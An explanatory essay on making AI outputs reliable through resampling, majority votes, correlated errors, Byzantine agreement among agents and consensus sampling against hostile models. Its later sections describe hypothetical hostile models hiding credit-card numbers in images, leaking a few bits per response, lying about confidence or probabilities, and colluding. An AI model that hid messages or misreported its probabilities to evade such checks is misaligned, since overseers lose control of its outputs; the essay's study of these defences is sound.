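A common alternative to voting is resampling, in which a system generates answers until one passes a test. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, argued that this method's accuracy is limited whenever the test sometimes accepts wrong answers. Suppose a model writes a correct program 10% of the time, and the tests accept every correct program and 5% of incorrect ones. Out of 1,000 programs, the tests accept 100 correct and 45 incorrect, so an accepted program is correct 69% of the time. More attempts make it more likely that some program passes, but they don't make an accepted program more likely to be correct.

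The maximum accuracy from resampling is lower for weaker models. If the model were right only 1% of the time, an accepted program would be correct about 17% of the time. Stroebl and colleagues also found that less accurate models tended to produce more wrong programs that passed the tests, so resampling could not make a weak model match a sufficiently strong one. When wrong answers were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

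The same limit applies to each step of a chain. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical task of 100 steps with up to 12 attempts at each. Half of all attempts fail the check, and 0.02% of accepted results are wrong. The task succeeds at least 95.6% of the time and takes fewer than 200 attempts on average. Unlimited retries would raise the success rate only to about 98%, because the wrongly accepted results remain. A million-step task would have the same 2% failure rate only if at most about one in 50 million accepted results were wrong. MAKER can reach such rates by requiring a wider voting margin, provided the right answer is the most common one on every step.

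Developers often use other language models as judges when no reliable test exists. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) found that a third of wrong answers on one set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Calling a judge more times can also make accepted answers less likely to be right. Suppose half the candidate answers are right, and each call to a judge accepts a right answer 90% of the time and a wrong one 60% of the time. After one call, 60% of accepted answers are right. A majority vote over very many calls accepts almost every answer, so that share falls to about 50%. Iyengar proved that extra calls lower the share whenever they raise the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a larger factor than the rate for right ones, and found that this happened with real judges on the mathematics problems but not on a set of science questions.

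Voting among the answers themselves has a similar limit. Iyengar reports that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters eventually produced a right answer to 98% of another set of mathematics problems, but the accuracy of its majority vote stayed near 43%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains that more samples help the model find a right answer, but a vote returns that answer only if it is the most common one.

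## Majority votes when errors are correlated: the Condorcet jury theorem

The best-known argument for trusting a majority is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. A group votes between two answers, one of them right. Condorcet assumed that each member is right with the same probability p, greater than one half, and that the votes are independent. The majority is then more likely to be right in a larger group (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties), and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

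If each voter is independently right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784. Eleven voters reach about 92%, and 101 voters exceed 99.99%. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), a secret ballot stops voters from copying one another but does not guarantee independence, because their votes can still have common causes, such as a misleading witness or a shared way of thinking. Runs of one AI model also have common causes, since they share their training, prompt and input.

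### Counting correlated votes

To calculate how correlation affects the vote count, let each vote score 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A vote that is right with probability p has variance p(1 − p). Let ρ be the correlation between any two votes, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together.

The variance of the total is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, each equal to ρp(1 − p). Dividing by N² gives the variance of the share of votes that are right:

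p(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N.

For M independent votes, the variance would be p(1 − p)/M. The N correlated votes therefore vary as much as a smaller number of independent ones, known as the effective number of votes:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Eight votes with a correlation of ρ = 0.3 count as about 2.6 independent votes (example from Nitarach, 2026, *Model Capability Dominates*). At the same correlation, a hundred votes count as about 3.3, and the total can never exceed 1/ρ, or 3⅓, however many votes are added.

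The formula describes how much the vote share varies but doesn't give the probability that the majority is wrong, which also depends on how the errors are distributed.

### A common cause

Suppose 11 voters answer yes-or-no questions. On 95% of the questions, each voter is right with probability 0.9. The other 5% are misleading, and each voter is right with probability 0.2. Within each kind of question, the voters' errors are independent.

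| Voters | Right on ordinary questions | Right on misleading questions | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% | 86.5% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 10.4% | 92.9% |
| 11 | 99.97% | 1.2% | 95.03% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 95% |

Voting raises overall accuracy from 86.5% to about 95%, but lowers accuracy on the misleading questions from 20% to about 1%. If the 11 votes had been fully independent and each 86.5% accurate, the majority would have been right 99.85% of the time.

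The votes are correlated because one voter's error raises the chance that the question is misleading from 5% to 30%, and so raises the chance that a second voter is also wrong from 13.5% to 31%. The size of the majority is little help in telling whether it is right, because about nine of the 11 voters typically agree on the wrong answer to a misleading question, and about ten agree on the right answer to an ordinary one.

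The correlation between votes in this example is about 0.2, so the 11 votes count as about 3.7 independent votes. If the voters were instead always right on 56% of questions and right 69% of the time on the rest, their average accuracy, correlation and effective number would be almost the same. But each voter would be more likely to be right than wrong on every question, so the majority would be right about 96% of the time with 11 voters and approach 100% with more. Two groups can therefore have about the same effective number even though adding voters eventually makes only one of them reliable.

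One way to repair Condorcet's theorem is to require votes to be independent only when their common causes are held fixed, as the example does by separating the two kinds of question. But then voters must be right more than half the time under every combination of causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tension between these requirements, since the more circumstances we hold fixed to make the votes independent, the more likely it is that some of those circumstances mislead most voters.

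Under a weaker condition, the majority's accuracy never falls as the group grows, although it usually stops short of 100%. The condition is that, for any margin, voters' accuracy is that far above one half at least as often as it is that far below. The example with misleading questions violates this condition because it has questions that voters answer with 20% accuracy but none with 80% accuracy to balance them. The majority's accuracy in that example peaks at 11 voters and then falls back towards 95%.

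### Jurors who share their evidence

In a courtroom, the main common cause is the evidence. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, imagine that the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. Every juror may find the hair convincing, and a larger jury will not correct the mistake.

One argument against Condorcet's independence assumption starts with an observer who knows that a defendant is guilty and sees the first ten jurors vote "not guilty". The observer would conclude that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to be wrong too. If the votes were independent given the truth, the first ten would not help predict the eleventh.

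Dietrich and List therefore assume that votes are independent given the evidence, and that each juror is more likely than not to interpret the evidence as an ideal observer would. As the jury grows, the probability that the majority agrees with the ideal observer approaches 1, but the probability that the majority is right approaches only the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

This limits how much even a unanimous verdict can prove. Suppose half of all defendants are guilty, and the evidence is misleading in one case in ten, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. A unanimous "guilty" from ten million jurors then makes guilt 90% likely. If the court requires a 95% probability of guilt, no jury is large enough to justify a conviction.

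Repeated runs of a model on one invoice are like jurors who all see the same evidence. More runs give a better estimate of how the model tends to interpret the invoice, but no new information about whether the goods arrived. A delivery record could be more useful than a thousand extra runs. Dietrich and List note that Condorcet's assumptions may hold when each juror has a separate, independent piece of evidence.

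The discussion in Christiano's scheme gives each agent more information, but it also makes their votes more alike, so one persuasive but false argument can mislead them all.

### Programs written separately

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer takes the majority output. Engineers hoped that programs written by different people would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

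Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to analyse radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked without discussing the task, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million tests.

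Six of the programs never failed, and all but four were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found occurred in more than one program. For example, three points lie on a line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot to check for 180. This mistake made one program fail 231 tests and another fail 37, and the first program also failed every test that the second failed. Programs from different universities shared faults, and the students gave very similar answers when asked which parts of the task were hardest.

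Knight and Leveson warned that the result came from a single small program and might not apply to others. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than theory predicts, not that it is useless. Some proponents of the method disputed the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the test with AI systems as the programmers. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the initial tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake was again geometric. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given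 size, many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three.

| | Single programs | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per million tests | 387 | 131 |
| Share that never failed | 56% | 68% |
| Worst result, failures per million | 10,469 | 419 |

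Voting cut the average number of failures by two-thirds. If the failures had been independent, the number would have fallen by more than 99.9%, to about one failure in three million tests. Voting almost eliminated the errors that only one program made, including most of the worst program's errors. It did not help when two of the three programs shared the mistake about circles.

### Repeated samples of one model

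Samples from one model can have almost perfectly correlated errors even if they vary independently around the model's average answer to each question. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) shows this in a test where models estimate unknown quantities. For a given question, a model's samples scatter around its average answer with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. But if that average is far too high, every sample shares the error, so averaging many samples removes only the scatter.

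A vote returns the most common answer, so its accuracy over many samples approaches the share of questions where that answer is right, as *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) notes. That share is 95% in the example with misleading questions.

With more than two possible answers, the right one can win even if the model gives it less than half the time. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over 20 wrong answers. Each wrong answer gets 3% of the votes, so the right one wins easily. If all the errors go to one plausible wrong answer, that answer wins with 60% of the votes.

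Yes-or-no judgements offer no such protection, and repeated sampling often barely changes them. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four tasks, such as checking whether a program is correct. They modelled each vote as depending on a hidden score, partly shared with the other voters and partly individual. For repeated samples of one model, the median correlation between two voters' hidden scores (the latent correlation) was 1.00, and a vote among three samples produced almost no improvement.

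### Votes of different models

For models from different families, the latent correlation averaged about 0.6, which is lower than for copies but still high. Latent correlation differs from ρ, the correlation between the votes themselves. For two voters that are each right 80% of the time, a latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.37.

In Li and Hai's simplest model, every voter is right with probability p and every pair has the same latent correlation r. An infinitely large majority is then wrong with probability

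Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√r),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With p = 0.8 and r = 0.6, voting reduces the error from 20% to about 14% at best. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a similar limit, and finds that combining models brings no gain at all when their errors are perfectly correlated.

Correlation weakens unanimity even more. Suppose each of five agents approves a quarter of fraudulent invoices, and the company pays an invoice only if all five approve it. The company then pays about 0.1% of fraudulent invoices if the agents err independently, and about 5% with a latent correlation of 0.6.

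*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer. Across 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one-third if each had picked a wrong option at random. Across 349 models on another set, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even after controlling for shared developers and similar sizes.

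Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, because test writers often make some wrong options more tempting than others. Part of the agreement may therefore come from the questions, not from flaws that the models share. Either way, it makes a majority vote less reliable. But agreement among wrong answers doesn't measure how often two models are wrong together, so it can't be used as ρ in the formula for the effective number.

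Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured ρ, the correlation between judges' errors, for nine models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item on average. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with a predicted rate of about 94% for independent judges with the same error rates on items of similar difficulty.

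The task probably makes the models look worse than they are. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which those people disagreed. Some of the shared errors may therefore be reasonable readings. But even when all nine models agreed, they matched the human majority only 91% of the time, so unanimity was a weaker sign of correctness than it seemed.

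### Choosing who votes

The best of Kohli's nine judges scored 71.8%, about the same as the majority. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. Correlated errors are one reason a panel can fail to beat its best judge, and unequal ability is another. If one voter is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, a majority of the three is right only 79% of the time, even when all the errors are independent, because the weaker voters outvote the stronger one too often.

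Both effects appear in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote scored 84.3%, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. Models that got the same question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, and the average model scored about 74.6%. Voting is therefore useful to someone who doesn't know which model to trust, although Manrique and colleagues conclude that it does not help. Someone with a few hundred questions and reliable answers to them can find the best model and use that instead.

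At least one of the models was right on 98.4% of the questions, which Manrique and colleagues interpret as a sign that the group "knows" the answer. This is weak evidence, because each question had four options, so at least one of 15 models guessing independently at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

Developers might try to make one model's votes more independent by varying its instructions. Nitarach tested this on 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. Using the same prompt for eight attempts at each problem, then a vote weighted towards more confident attempts, the model solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs. It solved 40, 40 and 38 with three mixtures of prompts, which told it on some attempts to start with small cases, work backwards or classify the problem first. Runs with the same prompt throughout ranged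 from 34 to 42, so these differences could easily be chance.

The new prompts also made the individual votes weaker, and any gain from variety had to make up for that. When all eight attempts used the same alternative strategy, the three strategies solved 37, 39 and 36 problems. A smaller model solved 31.0 on average with the same number of attempts, a much larger difference than any change of prompt produced.

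Using models from different companies also doesn't guarantee different mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed more on their errors, but only by about 2 percentage points on the first set of questions and 7 on the second. In the Colombian study, the strongest models gave similar answers regardless of who made them. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro's than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's. In the estimation test, different models' average errors correlated at 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme values. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others.

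Developers therefore have to measure which models fail together on their own task, using questions with known answers. The measurement may still miss inputs that an attacker has designed to fool several models at once. Removing the cause of the shared errors can work better than adding voters, as when MAKER discarded suspect answers in the Towers of Hanoi puzzle.

### Using the votes differently

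If paying a fraudulent invoice costs far more than delaying a genuine one, the company should require more approvals than a bare majority. Li and Hai estimated each model's error rates and correlations on half of their questions, chose the number of approvals needed, and tested the choice on the other half. Average losses fell by about 16% compared with majority voting. Roughly four-fifths of this reduction came from accounting for the different losses caused by the two kinds of error, and the rest from accounting for correlation.

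Giving some judges more weight helped less in Kohli's experiment. Even when the weighting methods could use the right answers, they closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. If nearly all the judges make the same mistake, reweighting them does not supply the missing information.

The reasoning behind the votes may contain some of that information. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) arranged several agents' reasoning as a tree that splits wherever the agents disagree. They trained another model, the auditor, on cases with known answers so that it would compare the arguments at each split and not simply follow the majority.

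With small models on four sets of questions, this method was about 3 percentage points more accurate on average than counting votes. On school mathematics problems where the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right, the auditor recovered the right answer 65% of the time. But the auditor can choose only among the lines of reasoning it receives, so it is less likely to find the right answer when every agent makes the same mistake.

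## Malicious components: Byzantine agreement and consensus sampling

Shared mistakes weaken a vote even when no voter is malicious. A malicious voter can do more damage because it can send conflicting messages to different members. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault, in which a component may send any message, or none, to each of the others.

The term "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which generals camped around a city must agree whether to attack or retreat. They communicate by messenger, and some of them are traitors.

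### One liar among three

Suppose a company divides its invoice work among three agents. A checker reads each invoice and sends a verdict to a payer, which transfers the money, and to a bookkeeper, which records the outcome. If the checker is honest, the others should follow its verdict. Even if the checker is malicious, the payer and the bookkeeper should act on the same verdict, or the books will be wrong. They can check by telling each other which verdict they received.

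Suppose the checker tells the payer to pay, but the bookkeeper reports that the checker told it to reject. Either the bookkeeper is lying or the checker sent two different verdicts, and the payer receives the same messages in both cases. If the bookkeeper is the liar, the payer must follow the honest checker and pay. Since the payer can't tell the two cases apart, it must also pay when the checker is the liar. By the same reasoning, the bookkeeper must reject whenever the checker tells it to, whatever the payer reports. A lying checker can therefore make the payer pay an invoice that the bookkeeper records as rejected. Exchanging more messages doesn't help if the liar keeps its lies consistent.

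Adding a second bookkeeper solves the problem. The three receivers tell one another what the checker sent them, and each follows the majority. If one receiver lies about an honest checker, each honest receiver has two true reports and one false one. If the checker is the liar, all three receivers are honest, so they have the same three reports and reach the same decision.

In general, a group needs at least 3f + 1 agents to withstand f liars. Lamport and colleagues derive this from the case of three agents, which cannot withstand one liar. If some method let six agents withstand two liars, three agents could use it to withstand one by each playing the part of two of the six, since a single liar would control only two parts. Settling for approximate agreement, such as attacking within ten minutes of each other, doesn't lower the requirement.

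Their method for larger groups repeats the exchange of reports, so the number of messages grows quickly. Agreeing on one verdict takes 9 messages with four agents and one liar, 156 with seven agents and two liars, and 3,609 with ten agents and three liars.

Unforgeable signatures make the problem much easier. If the checker signs contradictory verdicts, the payer and the bookkeeper can compare them, see that the checker lied, and fall back on a rule such as rejecting the invoice. Three agents can then withstand one liar, and the honest members of a larger group can agree no matter how many liars there are. But a signature proves only who sent a verdict, so a malicious checker can still sign the same wrong verdict for everyone.

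Signatures are enough only if agents can tell when a message is missing. On the internet, a silent agent may be malicious or just slow. A group of n agents must therefore be able to proceed after n − f of them reply. The f missing agents may all be honest but slow, and f of the replies may be false. The honest replies outnumber the false ones only if n − 2f is greater than f, which again requires at least 3f + 1 agents. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) describes a file system that works under these conditions and was only 3% slower than a standard one. A user accepts a result once f + 1 copies of the system return it, because at least one of those copies must be honest.

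Many AI systems can avoid the 3f + 1 requirement. If a trusted program gives every agent the same input and counts the votes itself, no agent can tell different listeners different things. A majority vote among 2f + 1 agents then withstands f liars, provided that all the honest agents give the same answer.

### When more than f components fail

All these guarantees assume that at most f components are faulty. A group of seven agents can tolerate two faulty ones. If each agent independently has a 1% chance of being faulty, three or more of the seven are faulty about 3 times in 100,000. If the agents also share a flaw that makes all of them fail on one input in a thousand, the group fails about 30 times as often as it would with independent faults alone.

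Castro and Liskov assume that computers fail independently. For this to hold when attackers are involved, they say that each computer should run a different version of the program on a different operating system, with its own administrator and password. Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs can still share mistakes.

In February 2025, a shared mistake disrupted Holesky, a network for testing changes to the Ethereum blockchain. Computers on the network vote on which blocks of transactions are valid, and they run programs written by several independent teams. Sigma Prime's *The Pectra Holesky Incident* recounts that three of these programs, Geth, Nethermind and Besu, had the same setting wrong and accepted an invalid block. More than two-thirds of the network ran one of the three, so the invalid block won the vote.

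Developers found the cause within an hour and soon released a fix, but the network had problems for a long time afterward. Programs without the mistake were affected too, because they were designed to follow the version of events with the most votes. The team behind one of them, Lighthouse, had to add a way for operators to reject the block manually. Three teams had made the same configuration error, and under the voting rules the resulting version of events became the official record, even though nobody had attacked the network.

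The number of faulty agents may also grow over time. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that malicious instructions can spread from one agent to the next, so a group that starts with one compromised agent may soon have more than f.

### Agreement among language-model agents

The theorems show that a suitable procedure exists, but a group of language models that simply talk to each other may not follow one. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of 4 to 16 agents to agree on a number between 0 and 50. No agent was malicious or had any reason to prefer one number to another, yet only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. Most of the others ran out of time. The larger of two Qwen models succeeded 75% of the time when the prompt did not mention malicious agents and 59% when it warned that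 some might be present.

Adding malicious agents made agreement even rarer, but seldom led the group to a false agreement. Each malicious agent had to send the same message to everyone, so the experiment did not test agents that tell different recipients different things, the behavior that makes Byzantine faults hardest to handle.

A fixed rule can help the agents agree. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) ran a similar game with 15 honest agents and two malicious ones, all using a small Llama model. They did ten runs at each of three levels of randomness, and the honest agents agreed in eight, one and none of the ten. When a program removed the two highest and two lowest numbers before each agent saw the proposals, the honest agents agreed in all 30 runs. The program also worked when it assumed more malicious agents than there were. However, the malicious agents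 were told to push towards the ends of the range, and those are the numbers the program removes. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an attacker who chose less extreme numbers could evade it.

Most tasks given to language models do not produce a number that a program can sort. One alternative is to ask how confident each agent is and give confident agents more influence. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that such a system can work with six malicious agents out of seven, far beyond the classical limit of two. But the malicious agents were mostly just weaker models, and each test used only ten questions, chosen to separate strong models from weak ones. In one test on school mathematics, 70% of the group's first answers were right, so the six "malicious" agents must have been right at least 65% of the time, even if the one honest agent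 made no mistakes.

A real adversary would also lie about its confidence. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four strong honest agents, two weak ones and one adversary that always claimed to be 100% confident. With all agents able to communicate with each other, the strong agents' accuracy on 30 common-sense questions fell from 85% to 17%.

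Lee and colleagues instead propose a method in which each agent scores the answers it receives, discards some of those it rates below its own, and revises its answer using the rest. With this method, the strong agents' accuracy barely changed, from 83% to 82%. On 100 harder mathematics problems, the strong agents' accuracy fell from 81% to 78%, while the weak agents' rose from 26% to 34%. The method limited the adversary's damage, but the strong agents gained nothing from working together. It would also fail if the adversary found a wrong answer that the honest agents all rated highly.

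*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) describes a system in which some agents write answers in parallel and others score them independently. The system then picks the winner using a rule that limits the influence of extreme scores. No agent leads the discussion, so consecutive malicious leaders can't delay the group.

### Consensus sampling

Scoring an answer helps only if the scorer can recognise a bad one, and sometimes nobody can. A model could hide a stolen credit card number in an ordinary-looking picture, or a security hole in a long program, in ways that cryptographers have proved no practical inspection will detect. There is also no single right picture or program to compare the output with.

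Adam Kalai, Yael Kalai and Or Zamir proposed a way around this in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, first released in November 2025. A language model assigns a probability to every possible output. A picture with a hidden message may look normal, but the model that made it gives it a much higher probability than an ordinary model would. Their algorithm therefore compares the probabilities that several models give to an output, without examining the output's content.

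The user supplies k models, a number s of them that are assumed to be safe, and a maximum number of tries R. The algorithm doesn't know which models are the safe ones. On each try, it does the following:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output y from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives to y, and sort these probabilities from smallest to largest.
3. Accept y with probability equal to the average of the s smallest, divided by the average of all k.

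If the algorithm accepts y, it returns y and stops. If it has accepted nothing after R tries, it abstains.

In the example of the supplier that billed for 120 chairs after delivering 100, suppose there are three models (k = 3), two of which are safe (s = 2). The safe models, A and B, each have a 1% chance of making the disastrous proposal to pay in full and approve all future bills. Model C is hostile and always makes that proposal.

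| Proposal | A | B | C | Average of all three | Average of two smallest | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for 100 chairs | 50% | 30% | 0% | 26.7% | 15% | 56% |
| Ask for a corrected bill | 29% | 49% | 0% | 26% | 14.5% | 56% |
| Ask for the missing chairs | 20% | 20% | 0% | 13.3% | 10% | 75% |
| Pay in full, approve future bills | 1% | 1% | 100% | 34% | 1% | 3% |

A model picked at random would make the disastrous proposal 34% of the time. With one try, consensus sampling returns it 1% of the time, returns a good proposal 39.5% of the time, and otherwise abstains. With five tries, it returns the disastrous proposal 2.3% of the time and abstains 7.5% of the time.

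### Why the risk stays low

The main guarantee is that the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the safest s models.

To see why, consider one try. The algorithm draws an output y with probability equal to the average of the probabilities that the k models give it. It then accepts y with probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these divided by the average of all k. The average of all k cancels, so the chance of returning y is the average of the s smallest probabilities, which is at most the average over any s models, including the s safest. Summing over all unsafe outputs shows that the risk of one try is at most the average risk of the s safest models. The risk over R tries is at most R times that average.

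The proof holds for any set of unsafe outputs, so nobody has to define or recognise what is unsafe. It also holds whatever the other k − s models do. In the example, C cannot raise the risk of one try above 1%, because its probability for the disastrous proposal is among the two smallest only if it is as low as A's or B's.

Put another way, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir prove that the hostile models have no more influence than if they could only choose which of R outputs drawn from the safe models to return, if any. With three tries, they have four choices (one of the three outputs, or none), so they can convey at most two bits of secret information in each response.

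However, the algorithm needs the true probabilities. Suppose C always makes the disastrous proposal but reports that it does so only 1% of the time. All three reported probabilities are then 1%, so the algorithm accepts the proposal whenever C makes it. The operator therefore has to compute the probabilities directly from the models instead of relying on reported ones.

Consensus sampling protects against a hostile minority of models, provided that the remaining models already have a very low risk. Running it on several copies of a safe model does not make that model safer. Suppose Christiano's agent has 99 good answers and one bad one, all equally likely. Three copies would assign the same probability to any given answer, so the algorithm would accept every draw and still return the bad answer 1% of the time.

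### How often the algorithm abstains

An algorithm that always abstained would be safe but useless. How often this one abstains depends on the overlap between the safe models. The overlap of two models is the smaller of the two probabilities they give to each output, summed over all outputs. It ranges from 0, for models that never produce the same output, to 1, for identical models. In the example, A and B have an overlap of 0.8.

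With three models, two of them safe, at least one of the two smallest probabilities for any output comes from a safe model. The larger of the two smallest is therefore at least as high as the lower of the safe models' probabilities, and the average of the two smallest is at least half that. Summing over all outputs shows that each try succeeds with probability at least half the overlap.

If the overlap is 0.2, each try succeeds at least 10% of the time, so the probability that the algorithm abstains after R tries is at most 0.9ᴿ. This is at most 35% for 10 tries and just under 1% for 44. The 10% success rate also limits the total risk to ten times the safe models' average risk, however many tries the user allows. For 44 tries, this is tighter than the general guarantee, which limits the risk to 44 times the average.

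In general, the chance of abstaining falls exponentially with R if a majority of the models are safe and overlap. The risk guarantee holds even without this majority, but the hostile models can then force the algorithm to abstain. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir also prove that any method that abstains less often has a higher worst-case risk relative to the safe models.

### A small test with hidden messages

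They tested the algorithm on pictures from Janus-Pro-7B, an open model, using 30 short prompts such as a lighthouse during a storm. Two of the three sources produced ordinary pictures, and the third hid a made-up 20-digit credit card number in each one. A decoder recovered the full number every time.

| Method | Abstained | Returned a picture with a hidden number |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of source | 0% | 33% |
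| Consensus sampling, 1 try | 37% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, 2 tries | 23% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, 3 tries | 10% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, 4 tries | 0% | 0% |

Finding no hidden numbers in only 30 prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to 12%. The test was also easy, and *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* calls it a sanity check. The hostile source gave probability 1 to its own picture and did not imitate the others. The two ordinary sources were the same model, so their overlap was perfect. In that case, theory predicts abstention rates of about 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%, which fit the results given the small sample. The experiment shows that the algorithm works on real image models, but it did not test whether separately trained models overlap enough for the algorithm to be usable.

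### Where overlap runs out

Separately trained models often have very little overlap when they write long texts. Suppose two safe models differ only in how often they choose each of two equally good phrasings. One model chooses the first phrasing 60% of the time, and the other 40%. Their overlap is 80% for a single choice, about 4% for 100 independent choices, and about one in six billion for 1,000. The algorithm would almost always abstain, even though either model's text would be fine.

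Real models may do better than this, because a good model tends to continue a text in the style it already has. But in earlier experiments, Nikhil Vyas, Sham Kakade and Boaz Barak, whose work on copyright inspired consensus sampling, found little overlap even between models trained in the same way.

Enough overlap is much easier to get when outputs are short and constrained. For a yes-or-no decision on an invoice, two models overlap whenever they tend to agree. For longer outputs, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir suggest, as future work, having a small, trusted model write the text using short hints from larger models that may not be trustworthy. Every version would then reflect the small model's style, which should increase the overlap.

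The guarantee also covers only one response at a time. If the risk is limited to one in 100,000 per response, an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day has up to about a 1% chance of producing at least one unsafe output each day. Leaked information also adds up. At two bits per response, a hostile model would need at least 34 responses to leak the 67-bit card number from the experiment, a small number for a busy system.

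Finally, the assumption that s models are safe has to hold for the prompt in question. To break this assumption with a backdoor, an attacker would have to secretly train more than k − s models to misbehave on a certain phrase. But some jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, work on many models at once. The three authors therefore expect their method to be more useful against backdoors than against jailbreaks of current models. The theorem still holds when a jailbreak works on many models, but it only guarantees a risk close to that of models that are no longer safe.

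### Reliable Consensus Sampling

In December 2025, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* proposed Reliable Consensus Sampling, a version that never abstains. It runs the same algorithm but records rejected outputs and their chances of acceptance. If all R tries fail, it shortlists up to s rejected outputs with the highest chances of acceptance. For each, it adds up the k − s largest probabilities the models gave it, then returns the output with the highest total.

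This adds a term to the guarantee, so the risk is now at most R times the safe models' average risk, plus the chance that all R tries fail multiplied by the chance that the final choice is unsafe. The chance that all R tries fail shrinks as R grows, so the paper treats the extra term as negligible. But when models hardly overlap, nearly every try fails, so the final choice determines almost all of the risk. The paper gives no useful limit on how often that choice is unsafe.

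The bill for the chairs shows how it can go wrong. With two tries, both fail 35% of the time, and the shortlist then contains both rejected proposals. With three models, two of them safe, the final step compares only the largest probability that any model gave to each proposal. The disastrous proposal wins whenever it is on the shortlist, because C gave it a probability of 100%. The system returns it about 30% of the time, compared with 1.6% for ordinary consensus sampling and 34% for a random choice. More tries reduce the problem, and with five the figure is about 4.2%, compared with 2.3% for ordinary consensus sampling.

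The paper's experiments simulated unsafe models by altering the safe models' probabilities. With safe models in the majority, the new version had a "safe rate" of 83%, compared with 20% for the original. This rate is the share of all runs that returned an output from a safe model, so it counts every abstention as a failure. The higher rate therefore doesn't by itself show that the new version returned fewer unsafe outputs.

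| | Output from a safe model | Output from an unsafe model | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus sampling | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| Reliable Consensus Sampling | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, unsafe models colluding | 1% | 16% | 83% |
| Reliable Consensus Sampling, unsafe models colluding | 68% | 32% | 0% |

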